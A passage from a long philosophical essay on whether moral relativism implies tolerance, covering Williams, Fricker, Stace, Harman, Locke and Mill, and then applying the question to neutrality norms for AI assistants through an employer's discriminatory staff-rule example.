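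He also denies that a policy of leaving other societies alone expresses relativism. Even anti-colonialists, who thought the European powers should leave everyone alone, were judging how Europeans ought to act. "It is better for them if we leave them alone" does not mean the same as "what they think is right for them".

People in the remote future are the one group we can affect even though our confrontation with them is notional. Williams says we should not try to seal our values into their society. To do so with confidence, we would have to believe our values were objective, and he thinks that belief is mistaken. This is the closest he comes to deriving restraint from relativism.

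Williams's advice not to fix the values of people who do not yet exist does not amount to a duty to tolerate practices we object to. He also wants us to pass on knowledge and free inquiry, and admits that free inquiry "demands some forms of life rather than others". He addresses the advice to people who share his doubts about objectivity, so his argument gives someone convinced that her values are objective no reason to hold back.

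### Fricker's objections

Williams allowed one exception. He thought people today may ask whether a past society was just, even if its way of life is no longer a real option. His reasons were that people in those societies also had conceptions of justice, that ours grew out of theirs in ways we can understand, and that we can call a social order unjust without asking whether anyone was to blame for it. So a modern reader may condemn the system of ranks that placed a samurai above a peasant.

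Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, considers this exception ad hoc. Many of our other moral concepts also developed from older versions, so if that justifies an exception for justice, it should justify one for them too. And if describing a living culture's sacrifices as "the deliberate killing of a captive" is enough for us to condemn them, it is hard to see why the same description should not be enough for sacrifices made centuries ago.

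She also asks why our ability to judge an outlook should depend on our ability to adopt it. Meiland had raised a similar doubt in 1979. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, gives a parallel from art, where we admire the old masters while knowing that it would be silly to try to paint exactly as they did. By the same reasoning, we can presumably condemn an outlook that we can no longer adopt.

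Fricker also objects that the test puts the boundary in the wrong place. A group of people today could not sincerely come to believe that women lack the moral standing to vote, or feel ashamed of showing their ankles, so Victorian morality is not a real option for us, yet Williams never claimed that we could not judge the Victorians. The test also gives the wrong result for some living cultures. Fricker thinks that if a group of Western liberals tried to adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, the result would be "Reality TV minus the TV", so by Williams's own definition their confrontation with the village is notional.

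This last objection matters for tolerance because it would extend the relativism of distance to people whom others can interfere with. The liberals would then not be entitled to call the village's outlook wrong. But they might still interfere with the village, because they would decide whether to do so by their own values.

### What can be said for Williams

Heysse replies to the problem about living cultures in a note, saying that "going over" to an outlook marks the distinction poorly. He argues that our confrontation with a present-day culture is not notional, even if we could never join it, because we and its members have to live on the same planet. This preserves Williams's claim about the present, but only by changing his definition.

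Fricker later gave a more charitable reading in a lecture, *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), which she published as *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*. She now thinks that Williams's view depends on whether we can have a real or imagined conversation with the other culture that helps us decide how to live, and very little on the possibility of conversion. In 1974 Williams had said that appraisal across a notional confrontation lacks the relation to our concerns that "gives any point or substance to appraisal". With a living culture, the conversation has already begun by the time we ask what to think of its values.

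This reading works well for the Yemeni village, and probably for the Victorians, whose arguments about votes for women are easy to follow and to answer. Ancient Greece is more difficult because Williams counted its outlook as beyond appraisal, yet in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) he used Greek ideas about shame to question modern assumptions about guilt. If Greek ideas can correct ours, the Greek outlook seems to be one we can argue with.

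Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by "outlooks". Gray takes distance relativists to allow moral assessment of contemporary societies and the recent past, and to make no moral assessment of the rest. How we count outlooks affects Fricker's objection. If Victorian morality and ours are two outlooks, we cannot go over to theirs. If they are two stages of one modern outlook, we already hold it and can criticise its earlier form. Williams's remark about large-scale systems favours broad outlooks, but a defender still has to say how broad they are, and breadth alone will not place the Yemeni village within ours.

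In his later paper "Human Rights and Relativism", Williams says that the relativism of distance concerns judgments that people "need not make". He is replying to Thomas Nagel, who thinks that a liberal considering a caste society must ask whether its inequalities are justified. Williams agrees if the society exists now. If it is ancient, he sees no need to behave like "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of its injustices. He thinks that some liberals lose confidence because they assume that liberalism, if correct, must apply to everyone who ever lived. They find it foolish to call all those people bad or stupid for not being liberals, so they doubt liberalism when they should doubt the assumption.

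If Williams claims only that we need not judge the distant past, showing that we can judge it does not refute him. But this claim is weak and hardly relativist, since an objectivist could also think it pointless to go through history judging the dead. Fricker points out that Williams normally called such judgments "inappropriate", a stronger claim that her objections do count against.

She thinks Williams kept the same argument throughout, including in "Subjectivism and Toleration" (1992), except that the 1974 paper allowed for notional confrontations between living cultures and the 1985 book did not. His view of tolerance did not change either. His 2005 remark that leaving people alone is not relativism agrees with what he wrote in 1972.

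Fricker would replace the relativism of distance with a *relativism of blame*. Her example is a schoolmaster who caned boys some decades ago, when most people thought it proper discipline. He acted wrongly, but we should not blame him, because his place in history kept him from seeing that. We may blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, because plenty of people in his own time could see what was wrong with killing a wife. A person's culture can excuse him just as his period can, so this view also affects what we say about living people. But it does not protect them from interference, since a parent who did not blame the schoolmaster could still take away his cane.

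### What Williams thought could support toleration

Williams found toleration puzzling even without relativism. He writes that it seems "at once necessary and impossible" (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Paradox of Tolerance*, 2013). People need toleration only when one group finds another's beliefs or way of life intolerable, and that group is the least likely to see why it should put up with them.

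Williams separated the practice of toleration from the attitude. In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?* (1996), he notes that seventeenth-century Holland treated its religious minorities more tolerantly than Spain did, but this does not show that the Dutch had a special virtue of toleration. In *Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?* (1996), he observes that toleration often comes from scepticism, indifference or a balance of power. A ruler may leave a sect alone because he doubts that anyone knows the truth about God, or because he could not defeat the sect. Neither reason requires him to think that moral truth is relative.

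Liberals offer a more principled basis for tolerance, the value of individual autonomy. A state that respects autonomy stays neutral between religions and lets people live by their own beliefs, as long as they do not impose them on others. But some of the groups who most need persuading do not value autonomy, at least not above obedience to God.

Williams also considered political power, and held that people who claim authority over others must offer good reasons for it. A government's first task is to provide order and safety, and if it terrorises its subjects it has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. In "The Liberalism of Fear", a lecture in the 2005 collection, he takes up the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that liberalism should begin from what the powerful can do to the weak, and from the memory of torture and persecution. Someone who accepts this view has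 a strong reason to oppose the persecution of heretics, whether or not she cares about autonomy.

Williams did not treat the evil of cruelty and fear as relative to a society's code. He thought the most basic violations of human rights were obvious and the main problem was to stop them. The fear of abused power, which is a reason to protect a religious minority from its own government, therefore also gives outsiders a reason to object when another government tortures its people.

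## Must a relativist put up with atrocities, and must an objectivist be intolerant?

Many people think that a relativist cannot consistently object when another society tortures or enslaves people. Some of them take this as proof that relativism is false. Others are drawn to relativism because they assume that anyone who believes in non-relative moral truths must be intolerant. Both groups rely on the link between relativism and tolerance that Williams attacked.

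### Stace's reply to Westermarck

Westermarck expected that people who gave up belief in an absolute moral standard would perhaps become more tolerant. In a passage that Ressler quotes from *The Concept of Morals* (1937), W. T. Stace replied that such people would tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice, cannibalism, slavery, torture and every other abomination that some moral code has approved. "But this is not the kind of toleration that we want", he wrote. As a refutation of relativism, the reply runs as follows:

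1. If relativism is true, we ought to tolerate any practice that accords with some society's code.
2. Some societies' codes have approved of burning widows.
3. We ought not to tolerate the burning of widows.
4. So relativism is false.

The vulgar relativist and the critic both rely on step 1, the claim that if relativism is true, we must be tolerant. The vulgar relativist uses it to argue for tolerance, and the critic, who denies that we must be tolerant, uses it to argue that relativism is false. But relativism could be true even if one society's code required its members to suppress human sacrifice, so step 1 is false and the refutation fails.

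Stace first says only that people who think any one standard is as good as any other are "likely to be more tolerant", a prediction like Westermarck's. He then predicts that they will tolerate everything on his list, but people can become more tolerant of unfamiliar marriages without becoming tolerant of slavery. Even if he were right, he would have shown that belief in relativism does harm, not that relativism is false.

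He also wrongly assumes that if codes have no common standard, they must be equally good. Someone who has no common measure for a sonnet and a bridge can't rank one above the other or call them equally good.

William Swabey defended Westermarck in 1942. According to Ressler, Swabey read Westermarck as recommending that we examine our moral judgments critically and keep only those that express our real feelings of approval and disapproval. Most people's horror at the burning of widows would presumably survive this examination. *Westermarck's Ethical Relativism* likewise says that critics have attacked relativist positions "which few have ever held".

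Philosophers later nicknamed Stace's form of argument the *argumentum ad Nazium*, although he wrote before the Nazis began their mass murders. Some people seem to draw the conclusion he feared. In Plough's *The Day No One Would Say the Nazis Were Bad*, a teacher describes a class in which nobody would call the Nazis bad and the students seemed to expect praise for giving the right answer. If relativism was their reason, they had misunderstood it, because a relativist can condemn the Nazis in several ways.

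### Condemning by one's own code

An appraiser relativist judges an act by her own code. If that code forbids slavery everywhere, she can truly say that slavery is wrong in any country, and if it requires her to help slaves escape, she ought to help them. But she has to grant that a slave-trader whose own code permits slavery also speaks truly when he calls it permissible.

In *Equal Validity or Nonneutrality*, Pérez-Navarro (2022) argues that a relativist need not grant this, relying on a distinction he draws in *The Way Things Go*. Under *contextualism*, as he uses the word, the truth of a moral claim depends on the context in which someone makes it, and so usually on the speaker's standard. Under *relativism*, in his narrower sense, it depends on the context from which someone assesses the claim, and so usually on the assessor's standard. The appraiser relativist who grants that the slave-trader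 speaks truly is therefore a contextualist.

Suppose Alice says that female genital mutilation is wrong and Beth says that it is not. According to contextualism, Beth's claim is true because it agrees with Beth's standard, and Alice has to admit this. Contextualism also counts Alice's claim as true, so Pérez-Navarro concludes that she can only suspend judgment about whether the practice is wrong, period. He thinks critics like Stace have contextualism in mind.

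Under relativism in his sense, Alice assesses Beth's claim by her own standard and finds it false. She knows Beth's standard gives a different answer, but she cannot "jump over" her own standard to a neutral position from which the two look equally valid. Similarly, a bystander who hears two people arguing about abortion joins the argument once he asks which of them is right, because he can answer only by his own standard. So this kind of relativism does not imply that anything goes, or even allow Alice to withhold her verdict.

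This is a good reply to Stace, but Pérez-Navarro probably concedes too much about contextualism. In July, a woman in London can grant that her cousin in Sydney is right when he says "It's winter here", and still be certain it is summer in London. Likewise, Alice can grant that Beth's claim is true by Beth's standard and still condemn the practice by her own. It becomes hard to say what Alice and Beth disagree about, which was Boghossian's objection to relativism, but Alice has no reason to withdraw her condemnation or to leave the practice alone.

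### Hitler and the contented gangster

Pérez-Navarro classes Harman as a contextualist whose view does imply that anything goes, but Harman's theory still allows very harsh judgments. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015), the Spanish edition of a 1975 article, Harman applies his relativism only to what he calls *inner judgments*, which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong *of him* to do it. He neither affirms nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

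An inner judgment implies that the person being judged has a reason to act as the speaker wants. Harman assumes that such reasons come from people's goals, desires and intentions, and that being rational isn't enough to supply them. So an inner judgment makes sense only about someone who shares the speaker's relevant intentions.

Harman imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the members of the "family" and despising everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Moral arguments would only amuse him, and Harman thinks it would misuse language to say he ought not to kill Ortcutt. But we can call him a criminal and send the police after him. Similarly, if beings from outer space attacked us without caring at all about human life, we could call them enemies and try to destroy them.

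Harman thinks that saying it was wrong *of Hitler* to order the extermination of the Jews sounds odd because it sounds too weak. In his view, this is because Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the considerations we would appeal to, not because of the scale of the crime. The same remark sounds less odd about Stalin, another mass murderer, if we imagine that Stalin dreaded the killings but thought the alternative would be worse. We can still say that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong. And if moral argument can't reach someone, other people have one less alternative to using force against him.

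Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, denies that "ought" has even this limit. Telling the gangster that he ought not to kill Ortcutt makes sense, even if it is pointless. The gangster would understand and agree if told that he *ought* to kill Ortcutt, and if a sentence makes sense, its denial should too. Someone might also have a good reason to say "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" to another person, such as a Kantian who hates murder but worries that the gangster has promised to commit this one. It would make no sense to tell anyone that a car did wrong when it hit a pedestrian. If Lomasky is right, we can say that Hitler ought not to have acted as he did, even if he would not have cared.

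Max Hocutt thought that Harman had not shown how a relativist could criticise another society's conventions from outside. According to Ressler, Hocutt proposed in 1986 that the relativist could appeal to "the interests of the people involved" rather than to a transcendent moral standard. She might argue, for example, that the Nazis' atrocities were ultimately against the Nazis' own interests.

People usually care about their own interests, so this kind of criticism might persuade them. But if only the perpetrators' interests count, the case against an atrocity depends on whether it harms them, and slave-owners may profit from slavery for generations. The case is much stronger if the victims' interests count too, since burning a widow against her will is plainly contrary to hers. But to conclude that the burning is wrong, relativists need a standard that gives weight to the widow's interests.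 They can find one in their own moral code, though the people who burn her may not accept it.

### What remains of the objection

Agent relativism is more vulnerable to the critics. An agent relativist may stop a man from burning a widow if her own code tells her to intervene, but if his code approves of the burning, she has to say he does no wrong.

Hurka (2021), in *Why social liberals are not moral relativists*, objects to this kind of verdict. If a culture thinks torturing children is acceptable, relativism about cultures implies that it *is* acceptable for them, and Hurka thinks almost nobody believes this. His objection does not mention tolerance, so it does not depend on step 1 of the argument drawn from Stace. A convinced agent relativist can accept the verdict, but most people are probably more certain that it is false than of any theory about moral truth.

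An appraiser relativist avoids the verdict, but like the citizen of L who criticised the missionary, she may give the person she condemns no reason to listen. She may be able to show a slave-trader that his code is inconsistent or that he has some facts wrong, but if he has made no such mistake, she has nothing more to show him.

An objectivist may do no better in practice, since the trader could laugh at her too. But she believes he has missed a moral truth, and would have missed it even if everyone shared his code. A relativist can say that the trader is mistaken by her own standards, but must admit that she is mistaken by his. Critics can reasonably see this as a weakness in relativism, but it does not give the relativist a duty to leave the trader alone.

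The Spectator (1938) reports another of Stace's objections, that relativism rules out moral progress. If an action is right as long as a social group believes it is right, a group that abolishes slavery has exchanged one code for another. A relativist can call the change an improvement by the new code, but it may be a decline by the old one. This objection does not depend on tolerance either, so a relativist who has answered the charge about atrocities still has to answer this objection.

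### How an objectivist can be tolerant

People who link relativism with tolerance often expect objectivists to be intolerant, and Pérez-Navarro gives an argument for this in *The Way Things Go*. He says that if an objectivist identifies her own standard with the objective one, she must think herself infallible and everyone who disagrees mistaken. If she admits she may not have the objective standard, she can never be certain about any moral question, and must suspend judgment even about female genital mutilation. He quotes Jesse Prinz, who thinks relativism spares people the choice between "debilitating self-doubt and arrogant self-assurance".

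But people can be confident without thinking themselves infallible. A doctor may be sure enough of a diagnosis to operate, while knowing that doctors sometimes misdiagnose. An objectivist can condemn genital mutilation with the same kind of confidence. Even if she had no doubts, she could think Beth mistaken without wanting to silence her. Pérez-Navarro himself follows Prinz in saying that relativism does not entail tolerance and only makes intolerance psychologically hard to sustain.

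Whether a practice is wrong and whether other people may stop it are separate questions. Someone can be certain that a man wrongs his brother by breaking a promise to visit him, and also that the police should not force him to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tolerance as a conflict between a negative reaction and a commitment that restrains it, such as respect for autonomy. An objectivist can regard both the negative judgment and the commitment as true for everyone.

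John Locke gave an argument of this kind for religious toleration in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). Governments act by force, and force can make people attend a church but can't make them believe what it teaches. So a ruler who persecutes people to give them true faith will fail. The argument is compatible with there being one true religion, so Locke could believe that his neighbour's religion was false and still conclude that the state should not try to force his neighbour out of it.

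The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has objected that governments can affect belief after all, since people often sincerely believe things without good reason. A government might influence belief indirectly, for example by controlling what people read. Waldron also points out that a regime can ignore the argument if it wants only outward conformity. These are serious weaknesses, but relativism would not repair them, because a persecutor who became a relativist could still want everyone to conform.

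John Stuart Mill's argument for freedom of thought in *On Liberty* (1859) begins with human fallibility. An opinion we silence may be true, and to assume otherwise is to assume we are infallible. A false opinion may contain part of the truth. Even a wholly true belief becomes a superstition if nobody ever has to defend it.

Mill argues that people should hear opinions they reject because this helps them discover and understand the truth. Relativism could weaken his argument. If a moral claim is true for a society just when it agrees with that society's code, a dissenter cannot show that the code's basic principles are false, so the society loses one of Mill's reasons for listening to her.

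Mill's case for liberty does not cover harming others, so it protects a person who says, at least in ordinary discussion, that widows ought to burn, but not one who burns a widow against her will. An objectivist can therefore explain why we should tolerate many things we think wrong, but not the practices on Stace's list.

### Locke, Proast and the converse question

Jonas Proast, a clergyman who attacked Locke's *Letter*, thought that religious toleration would lead to moral relativism. Ressler, relying on Adam Wolfson's study of the dispute, reports that Proast worried most about Locke's argument that princes disagree about which religion is true, so few people could hope to find the true one if everyone had to follow the religion of the court. Proast feared that this reasoning would lead people to give up their faith or to extend toleration from religion to morals.

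Some of Locke's remarks sound relativist, such as his statement that "every church is orthodox to itself; to others, erroneous or heretical". But this describes what churches think of one another and does not make each of them right. In his argument about princes, Locke assumes that religious truth is not relative to a court. If each court's religion were true for its own subjects, the princes' disagreement would lead nobody astray.

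Locke's answer to Proast depends on separating questions that reason can settle from those it cannot. He asks why anyone should beat him for the cut of his hair, for not wearing buskins (a kind of boot) or for eating meat on the road. Reason cannot settle such matters, and he thought salvation did not depend on them. Locke did not extend the same toleration to questions about what is good, because reason can investigate them and they are essential to salvation. He also refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought promises could not bind them.

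Ressler points out that this distinction is less helpful when people disagree about morality itself, since philosophers dispute whether reason can settle moral questions. He therefore offers a more general argument that tolerance does not entail relativism. A tolerant person may not know which view is correct, but her ignorance does not show that several views are correct. If she knows that only one view is correct, she is tolerating error. If she knows that none is correct, she is closer to a nihilist than a relativist. Her tolerance is accompanied by relativism, or at least pluralism, only if she believes that several views are correct, and she would have believed that before she became tolerant.

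Locke believed in one true religion and argued that the state should tolerate churches that did not teach it. If these views are consistent, a person can be tolerant without being a relativist.

Some people still make the move Proast feared. According to *A Quick-and-Dirty Argument Against Moral Relativism*, a lecturer's teaching page, they value tolerance and become relativists because it seems intolerant to evaluate other people's values objectively. Yet they also think everyone should be tolerant, which is an objective evaluation of other people's values. They face another problem with intolerant people because, as Karl Popper argued, a society that tolerates the intolerant without limit will lose its tolerance.

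People who give up their moral objections in order to be tolerant have nothing left to tolerate. The students who would not call the Nazis bad were not tolerating them, since they expressed no objection that they could have refrained from acting on. By contrast, a believer who thinks her neighbour's religion is false, and that the error matters a great deal, is tolerant if she could have his church closed but chooses not to.

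## Can relativism tell AI developers to build neutral or tolerant systems?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers moral questions from people in many societies, and the company that trains it has to decide how it should answer. Developers are therefore in something like the position of Williams's colonial officers, and the reasoning he attacked seems to offer them a simple rule:

1. Moral truth is relative to the code of a person or society.
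2. So no one may impose values on other people through an AI system.
3. So an AI system should stay neutral on contested moral questions, or follow each user's culture.

A *neutrality norm* is a rule that an AI system should not take or promote a side on contested moral questions. A rule that the system should follow each user's culture is different, and the two can conflict. If a user's culture expects everyone to speak up for its religion, a system that follows that culture will not be neutral about religion.

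### Who argues this way

Few people defend all three steps in print. The clearest statement of a similar argument comes from an opponent. *Open letter to Anthropic* (2026), posted on a personal website and addressed to the developer of the assistant Claude, claims that every major AI safety framework treats moral relativism as the safe default. According to the letter, the reasoning behind these frameworks is that people disagree about morality and "we shouldn't impose values", so systems should stay neutral and defer to users. This reasoning starts from the fact of disagreement, which objectivists also accept. The letter adds that such neutrality assumes that moral reality doesn't exist or that nobody can know it, but neither claim is relativism.

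In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels comes closer to arguing for the conclusion himself. He begins by observing that there is no universal agreement on one conception of the good life, and ends by saying that aligning AI with universal values "must, above all, mean the recognition of particularity". That "must" applies to everyone who builds AI, though his premise is again that people disagree.

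Other writers accept a kind of relativity without concluding that AI systems should be neutral or tolerant. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, call values "unambiguously relative". They infer that researchers should state which values a system has and whose they are. A developer could do that and still build a thoroughly partisan system.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) come closest to a relativist case in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually converge on one ethics, and regard morality as a contingent human construction. They think that building a single moral vision into AI risks becoming coercive, and they want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use. But they deny that this is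 relativism and call it "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". They favour customising systems because AI that ignores moral diversity will provoke resistance and destabilise institutions. This argument gives no reason to customise systems to someone who doesn't care about stability, whatever she thinks about moral truth.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also starts from disagreement when it opposes building one doctrine into AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) opposes this too, but explicitly declines to infer relativism from pluralism. The three-step argument is therefore a reconstruction of a common line of thought, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of these writers.

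### "No one may impose"

Step 2 contains the vulgar relativist's mistake. It is supposed to bind every developer, whatever their moral code, but according to step 1 a moral rule is true only relative to a code.

Gardels reports that in 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China declared that AI-generated content should "embody core socialist values" and must not undermine national unity. Suppose a developer's moral code agrees with this regulation. Relative to that code, the developer ought to build a system that promotes those values, and it would be wrong to build a neutral one. A relativist may dislike this result, but she can call it a mistake about morality only by her own code. In the earlier example, the members of society B are in the same position as this developer, because their code requires them to interfere.

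If step 2 is true only relative to the code of L, the liberal society from earlier sections, it binds only L's developers. They would build restrained systems while developers elsewhere built systems that promoted their own societies' values.

Many people would welcome a world in which each society had its own partisan AI. Gardels quotes Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who worries that American models are "shaping our cultural understanding of the world" although French and American values differ. Mensch proposes a European competitor. A French model could protect French values without being neutral about them, so even people who resent foreign systems' influence don't necessarily want neutral ones.

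### An employer's request

Suppose an employer lives in a society whose code permits excluding women from certain jobs. He asks an AI assistant to draft a staff rule that bars women from becoming site managers. A company in L trained the assistant, and by L's code both such exclusion and helping with it are wrong. A software business in a third country built the assistant into the personnel tool the employer uses, and by that business's code a supplier ought to serve clients according to their own customs. A woman on the employer's staff wants to be a site manager, and by her own code the rule would wrong her.

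| Whose code decides | Verdict on drafting the rule |
|---|---|
| The developer's | Wrong |
| The deploying business's | Right, and required |
| The employer's | Permissible |
| The excluded woman's | Wrong |

People who want an AI system to follow "the user's culture" have chosen the employer's code, presumably because he typed the request. But the rule will restrict the woman, who may never use the assistant. Even the employer's code doesn't clearly support his request, since it could allow him to exclude women without requiring foreigners to help.

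The woman's verdict depends on how large a group a moral code belongs to. If codes belong to whole societies, the code that applies to her accepts her exclusion, and the relativist has to say that by that code the rule does her no wrong. If codes belong to individuals or to smaller groups, such as a women's association she has joined, she can truly say that the rule wrongs her. Williams's example of the government of Ghana and the Ashanti raises the same difficulty.

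Agent relativists judge an act by the code of whoever performs it, but several parties contribute to this one. The employer issues the rule, the business supplies the tool, and the developer trained the assistant that writes the words. The assistant probably has no code of its own. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the ethics of present systems is only an extension of the ethics of their designers, and sometimes of their users. An agent relativist who treats the training as the developer's act must judge it by L's code, and will conclude that the developer ought to make the assistant refuse. Agent relativism then requires the developer to act on its own values, which step 2 was supposed to forbid.

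According to appraiser relativism, what each of the four people says is true by that person's own code. Letting the local code decide is no clearer, because the assistant may run on a server in one country while the staff rule takes effect in another.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes a related point without assuming relativism. He argues that asking whether a system is aligned requires asking for whom. Developers, companies and the people a system affects all have interests in it, and it can work almost perfectly for one group at the expense of another. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage such conflicts, partly by letting affected communities contest decisions. This would help the woman, but it assumes that she ought to have a say, which may not be true under her employer's code.

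Leibo and colleagues would also divide authority among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. That might be sensible, but somebody has to define each group's role, and in the employer's case that decision could determine whether the assistant drafts the rule.

### Three ways to be neutral

Even if all four people agreed that the assistant should be neutral, they could still disagree about whether it should refuse the request, set out the competing views or write what the employer asked for.

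Refusing to draft rules that exclude women looks neutral only if the assistant also refuses to draft rules that open jobs to them. Even then, refusing favours the existing practice, because a firm that has always excluded women can continue to do so without a new document.

Setting out the views is closer to what people usually mean by neutrality. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a way to measure it. An answer on a controversial topic is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage is as high as possible. If 80 per cent of those who support the exclusion approved of an answer but only 50 per cent of those who oppose it did, the answer would fail.

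This definition gives a small side as much weight as a large one. That may be fair, but it is a moral choice, and it conflicts with any code that gives dissenters no standing. A developer would also have to decide whether to consult people everywhere or only those in the employer's society, where opponents of the exclusion may be rare or afraid to speak. And the employer asked for a staff rule, which a balanced essay about women's employment would not give him.

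The assistant could instead comply, as a word processor does. It would treat users alike, because it would just as readily draft an inclusive rule for another employer. But it would have helped to exclude the woman, and she could reasonably say it was neutral only towards its users.

A society's code could require any of these responses. Relativism implies that the requirement would be true relative to that code, but it gives a developer no reason to prefer one response to the others.

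### Does following each user amount to relativism?

In her lecture slides *AI and Value Alignment*, the philosopher Katja Maria Vogt (2025) considers the proposal that a system's answers should match the outlook of whoever operates it. She objects that if this means any individual user's outlook, the proposal "amounts to relativism". In the 2024 version of the lecture, she only asked whether language models that adopt every user's perspective "embrace relativism".

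Vogt defines relativism roughly as the claim that all views are true, and objects that contradictory views cannot both be true in the same respect. Metaethical relativists hold a different view, that each verdict is true only relative to a moral code, so they can agree with her about contradictions.

Following users is also a policy, and a developer can adopt it without believing that every user is right. An interpreter at a divorce hearing translates the husband's accusations and the wife's denials without believing both. Similarly, an assistant can draft an employer's rule without implying that the rule is just.

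Vogt's objection is stronger when an assistant gives moral verdicts. Suppose it tells the employer that the exclusion is right and later tells the woman that it is wrong. If there is a non-relative truth about the exclusion, one of those answers is false. A developer who wanted both to be true would need something like relativism, with each answer true relative to the moral code of the person who asked.

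But relativism would only make the two answers consistent. It would not show that the assistant ought to agree with everyone, and it would not answer another of Vogt's objections, that following each user's outlook creates an echo chamber.

### From explaining a disagreement to acting on it

Lu reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of relativism in a more extreme case, where human morality conflicts with that of a future AI far more capable than any person. Lu says that relativism makes the conflict "easy" to describe, because the two sides would be judging from different background values, but gives "little help" in deciding what to do, because it supplies no criterion for choosing between the two moral systems.

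That criticism also applies to the employer and the developer. Lu suggests that relativists refuse to call people of other cultures mistaken because the relativists themselves would probably make the same judgments if they had grown up there. Lu thinks this reasoning fails for a superintelligent AI, since nobody can imagine growing up as one. A developer in L can imagine growing up in the employer's society, so she may blame him less, but she still has to decide whether her product should write his rule.

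Lu adds that objectivists do not do much better against a superintelligent AI. If there are moral facts, such an AI may be more likely than people to discover them, but trusting it completely could be dangerous. In the employer's case, an objectivist may judge the exclusion wrong but still wonder whether an assistant should enforce that judgement. Lu's criticism shows that explaining why people disagree is not enough to guide a developer, but it doesn't favour objectivism.

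A developer might try to build relativism into the assistant. Lu worries that a system with an overly relativist basis could behave unpredictably or arbitrarily. This is plausible because an assistant told that "what is right depends on the code" would still need a way to choose a code whenever the employer and the woman disagreed.

### What the repairs give a developer

The repairs discussed earlier add a moral principle to relativism, and they do not always favour neutrality. Suppose L's code contains Wong's justification principle, which requires people to justify interference to those it affects. The developer may be unable to justify L's view of women's work to the employer, but declining to draft the rule hardly interferes with him, since he can write it himself in ten minutes. The rule interferes much more with the woman. If she would still reject it when fully rational and well informed,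 the principle counts against helping to impose it on her.

Bennigson's argument might protect the employer because he does no wrong by his own society's code, but only if refusing to help counts as interference and the developer's code makes no exception for people who injure others against their will. A developer could also declare the neutrality norm the one non-relative moral truth, but she would then be assuming what step 3 was supposed to prove.

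The same principles support restraint more clearly when a request affects only people who consent. Suppose a couple who both want an arranged marriage ask the assistant to help plan introductions between their families. A developer in L may disapprove of arranged marriage, but if her moral code requires her to respect choices like theirs, she has a reason not to train the assistant to lecture them.

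So a developer who already accepts a suitable principle can have a duty of restraint in the cases it covers, but becoming a relativist doesn't add such a principle to a developer's moral code.

### A company with customers everywhere

The best defense of neutrality is that a company serving many societies has good reasons not to push its own morality on them, whether or not those reasons follow from relativism. In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, where ChatGPT's moral framework came from. In The Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Interview on Tucker Carlson Show* (2025), Altman says that ChatGPT allows many things he personally disagrees with. If a user's considered belief is that homosexuality is wrong, Altman doesn't think the AI should tell the user they are wrong or immoral, though it might suggest another way to think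 about it.

Altman's reasons concern his job and his customers. He says that he has to leave room for different moral views in running ChatGPT, that the company exists to serve its users, and that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use ChatGPT. He also worries that even small choices about the model's behaviour have large effects, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it.

An objectivist could accept all of these reasons for restraint. She might be certain that a user's view of homosexuality is false and still think that a company with such reach should not use that reach to correct people's morals. These reasons would be just as strong if relativism were false. A relativist who cared nothing for users' freedom and wanted everyone to share her moral code would have none of them, except perhaps a commercial one.

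These reasons also have limits that relativism doesn't explain. Altman says OpenAI draws "absolute bounds", and that helping people build biological weapons is not in society's interest. The moral code of someone who wants to build such weapons might approve of them, but Altman does not treat that as a reason to help.

The overall framework Altman describes is also less tolerant than it may sound. He wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, though Fortune (2025) reports that he admitted this is impossible to get perfectly right. An average would be a single standard for everyone, so the assistant would not follow the culture of a society whose values were far from that average. When Carlson asked whether he would accept an AI as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are, Altman appealed to the freedom of individual users instead of the average. The two policies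 can conflict in the employer's case, since an assistant that followed a worldwide average might condemn his rule, while one that left users free might allow it.

Altman also says that OpenAI respects different societies' laws. He can imagine ChatGPT presenting assisted dying as an option to a terminally ill person in a country where it is legal. Following local law would settle the employer's case if his country prohibited discrimination against women. If excluding women were legal, the developer would still have to decide whether legality was enough. Serving users would not be a fair way to decide, because the employer is a customer and the woman he wants to exclude may not be.

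## On what do neutrality norms for AI rest instead?

Altman argues for restraint on the grounds of users' freedom and the reach of one company, without mentioning relativism. The main published proposals for neutral or pluralistic AI do not rely on relativism either. They start from moral premises, such as that people are equals or that human life has value. We can test whether such a premise is non-relative by asking whether its defenders would still apply it to a society whose code rejects it, and mostly they would.

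### Fair principles for people who disagree

Much of the debate goes back to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, he argues that developers should look for fair principles for AI instead of trying to identify the true morality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even if we discovered the true moral theory, we could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason alone.
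2. So if we built that theory into AI, we would impose it on people who did not accept it.
3. When a technology is powerful, imposing values through it can become a form of domination.
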